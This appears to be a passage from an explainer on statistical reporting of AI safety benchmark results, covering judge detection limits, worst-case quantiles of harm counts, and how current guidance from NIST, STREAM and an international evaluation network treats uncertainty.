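"Similar batches" means batches from new prompts from the same source, not more batches from the same 200 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance.

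Every other entry in the report depends on how well the judge detects harm. If a check of 1,500 unflagged completions finds no harm, we can say with 95% confidence that the judge missed harm in fewer than 0.2% of unflagged completions. It could therefore have missed about 200 harmful completions among the 99,837 it didn't flag, which is more than the 163 it found. The confidence limits don't include this uncertainty, so they apply only to harm that the judge can detect.

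A table of the number of batches with each count needs only nine rows and lets readers calculate any other statistic, including a mid-quantile. Chernozhukov and colleagues similarly argue for publishing a confidence band for the whole distribution, because readers can use it to test hypotheses that the researchers never considered.

### What current guidance asks for

Most published safety results contain much less than this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Arawjo cites a finding that just 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

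The main international guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comes from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and choose statistics that suit the purpose, such as worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also recommends documenting the metric and aggregation method, checking automated judges against human judgments, and keeping full logs. The report above meets the statistical recommendations, but the evaluator would also have to record the model version, provider and test settings.

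The document mainly covers tests of capability. It excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what most harm counts measure. It also doesn't specify which worst-case statistic to use, so an evaluator could follow it and report 3, 3.62 or 14 as the worst case.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist gives the mean and the maximum as examples of suitable statistics. For a harm count, the maximum is hard to interpret because it tends to grow with the number of batches. If the table in the running example is the true distribution, the largest count is 9 or more in about 40% of evaluations with 50 batches and 87% of those with 200.

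In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), urging the agency to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity alongside averages. The table of counts would satisfy this request if the number of harmful completions is a fair measure of severity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further, arguing that when losses have a long tail, the tail is what evaluators should summarise.

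Yu and colleagues also recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency instead of a probability, since the test prompts may not resemble what users send. They suggest multiplying the rate of harmful answers to a type of request by that type's share of real queries. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. The adjusted estimates are about 1 and 7 harmful answers per 100,000 queries. The adjustment works for a mean but not for a quantile, which also depends on how the dangerous requests cluster.

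Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people, and recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample with human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. In its simplest form, the evaluator subtracts the judge's result from the human result on that sample and adds the difference to the judge's overall result. Suppose that people recheck 40 random batches and find more than 3 harmful completions in one batch, while the judge found more than 3 in two batches. The estimated share of batches above 3 falls from 5% to 2.5%, but its standard error rises from 1.5 to nearly 3 percentage points.

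STREAM also asks developers to state which results would confirm or rule out a concern, and whether they wrote this down before the test. For a count quantile, a developer might require the 95% upper limit for the 0.95 quantile to be at most 3. With 200 batches, the model passes if no more than four of them exceed 3, so the running example, in which ten do, fails. A model would pass 82% of the time if its true share of batches above 3 were 1.5%, and about 3% of the time if that share were 5%.

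Guidance written for averages can leave too little data for a quantile. The international document suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of test items to refine prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final result. An evaluator with 200 batches would then have 40 to 60 for the final result, but an upper limit for the 0.95 quantile requires at least 59.
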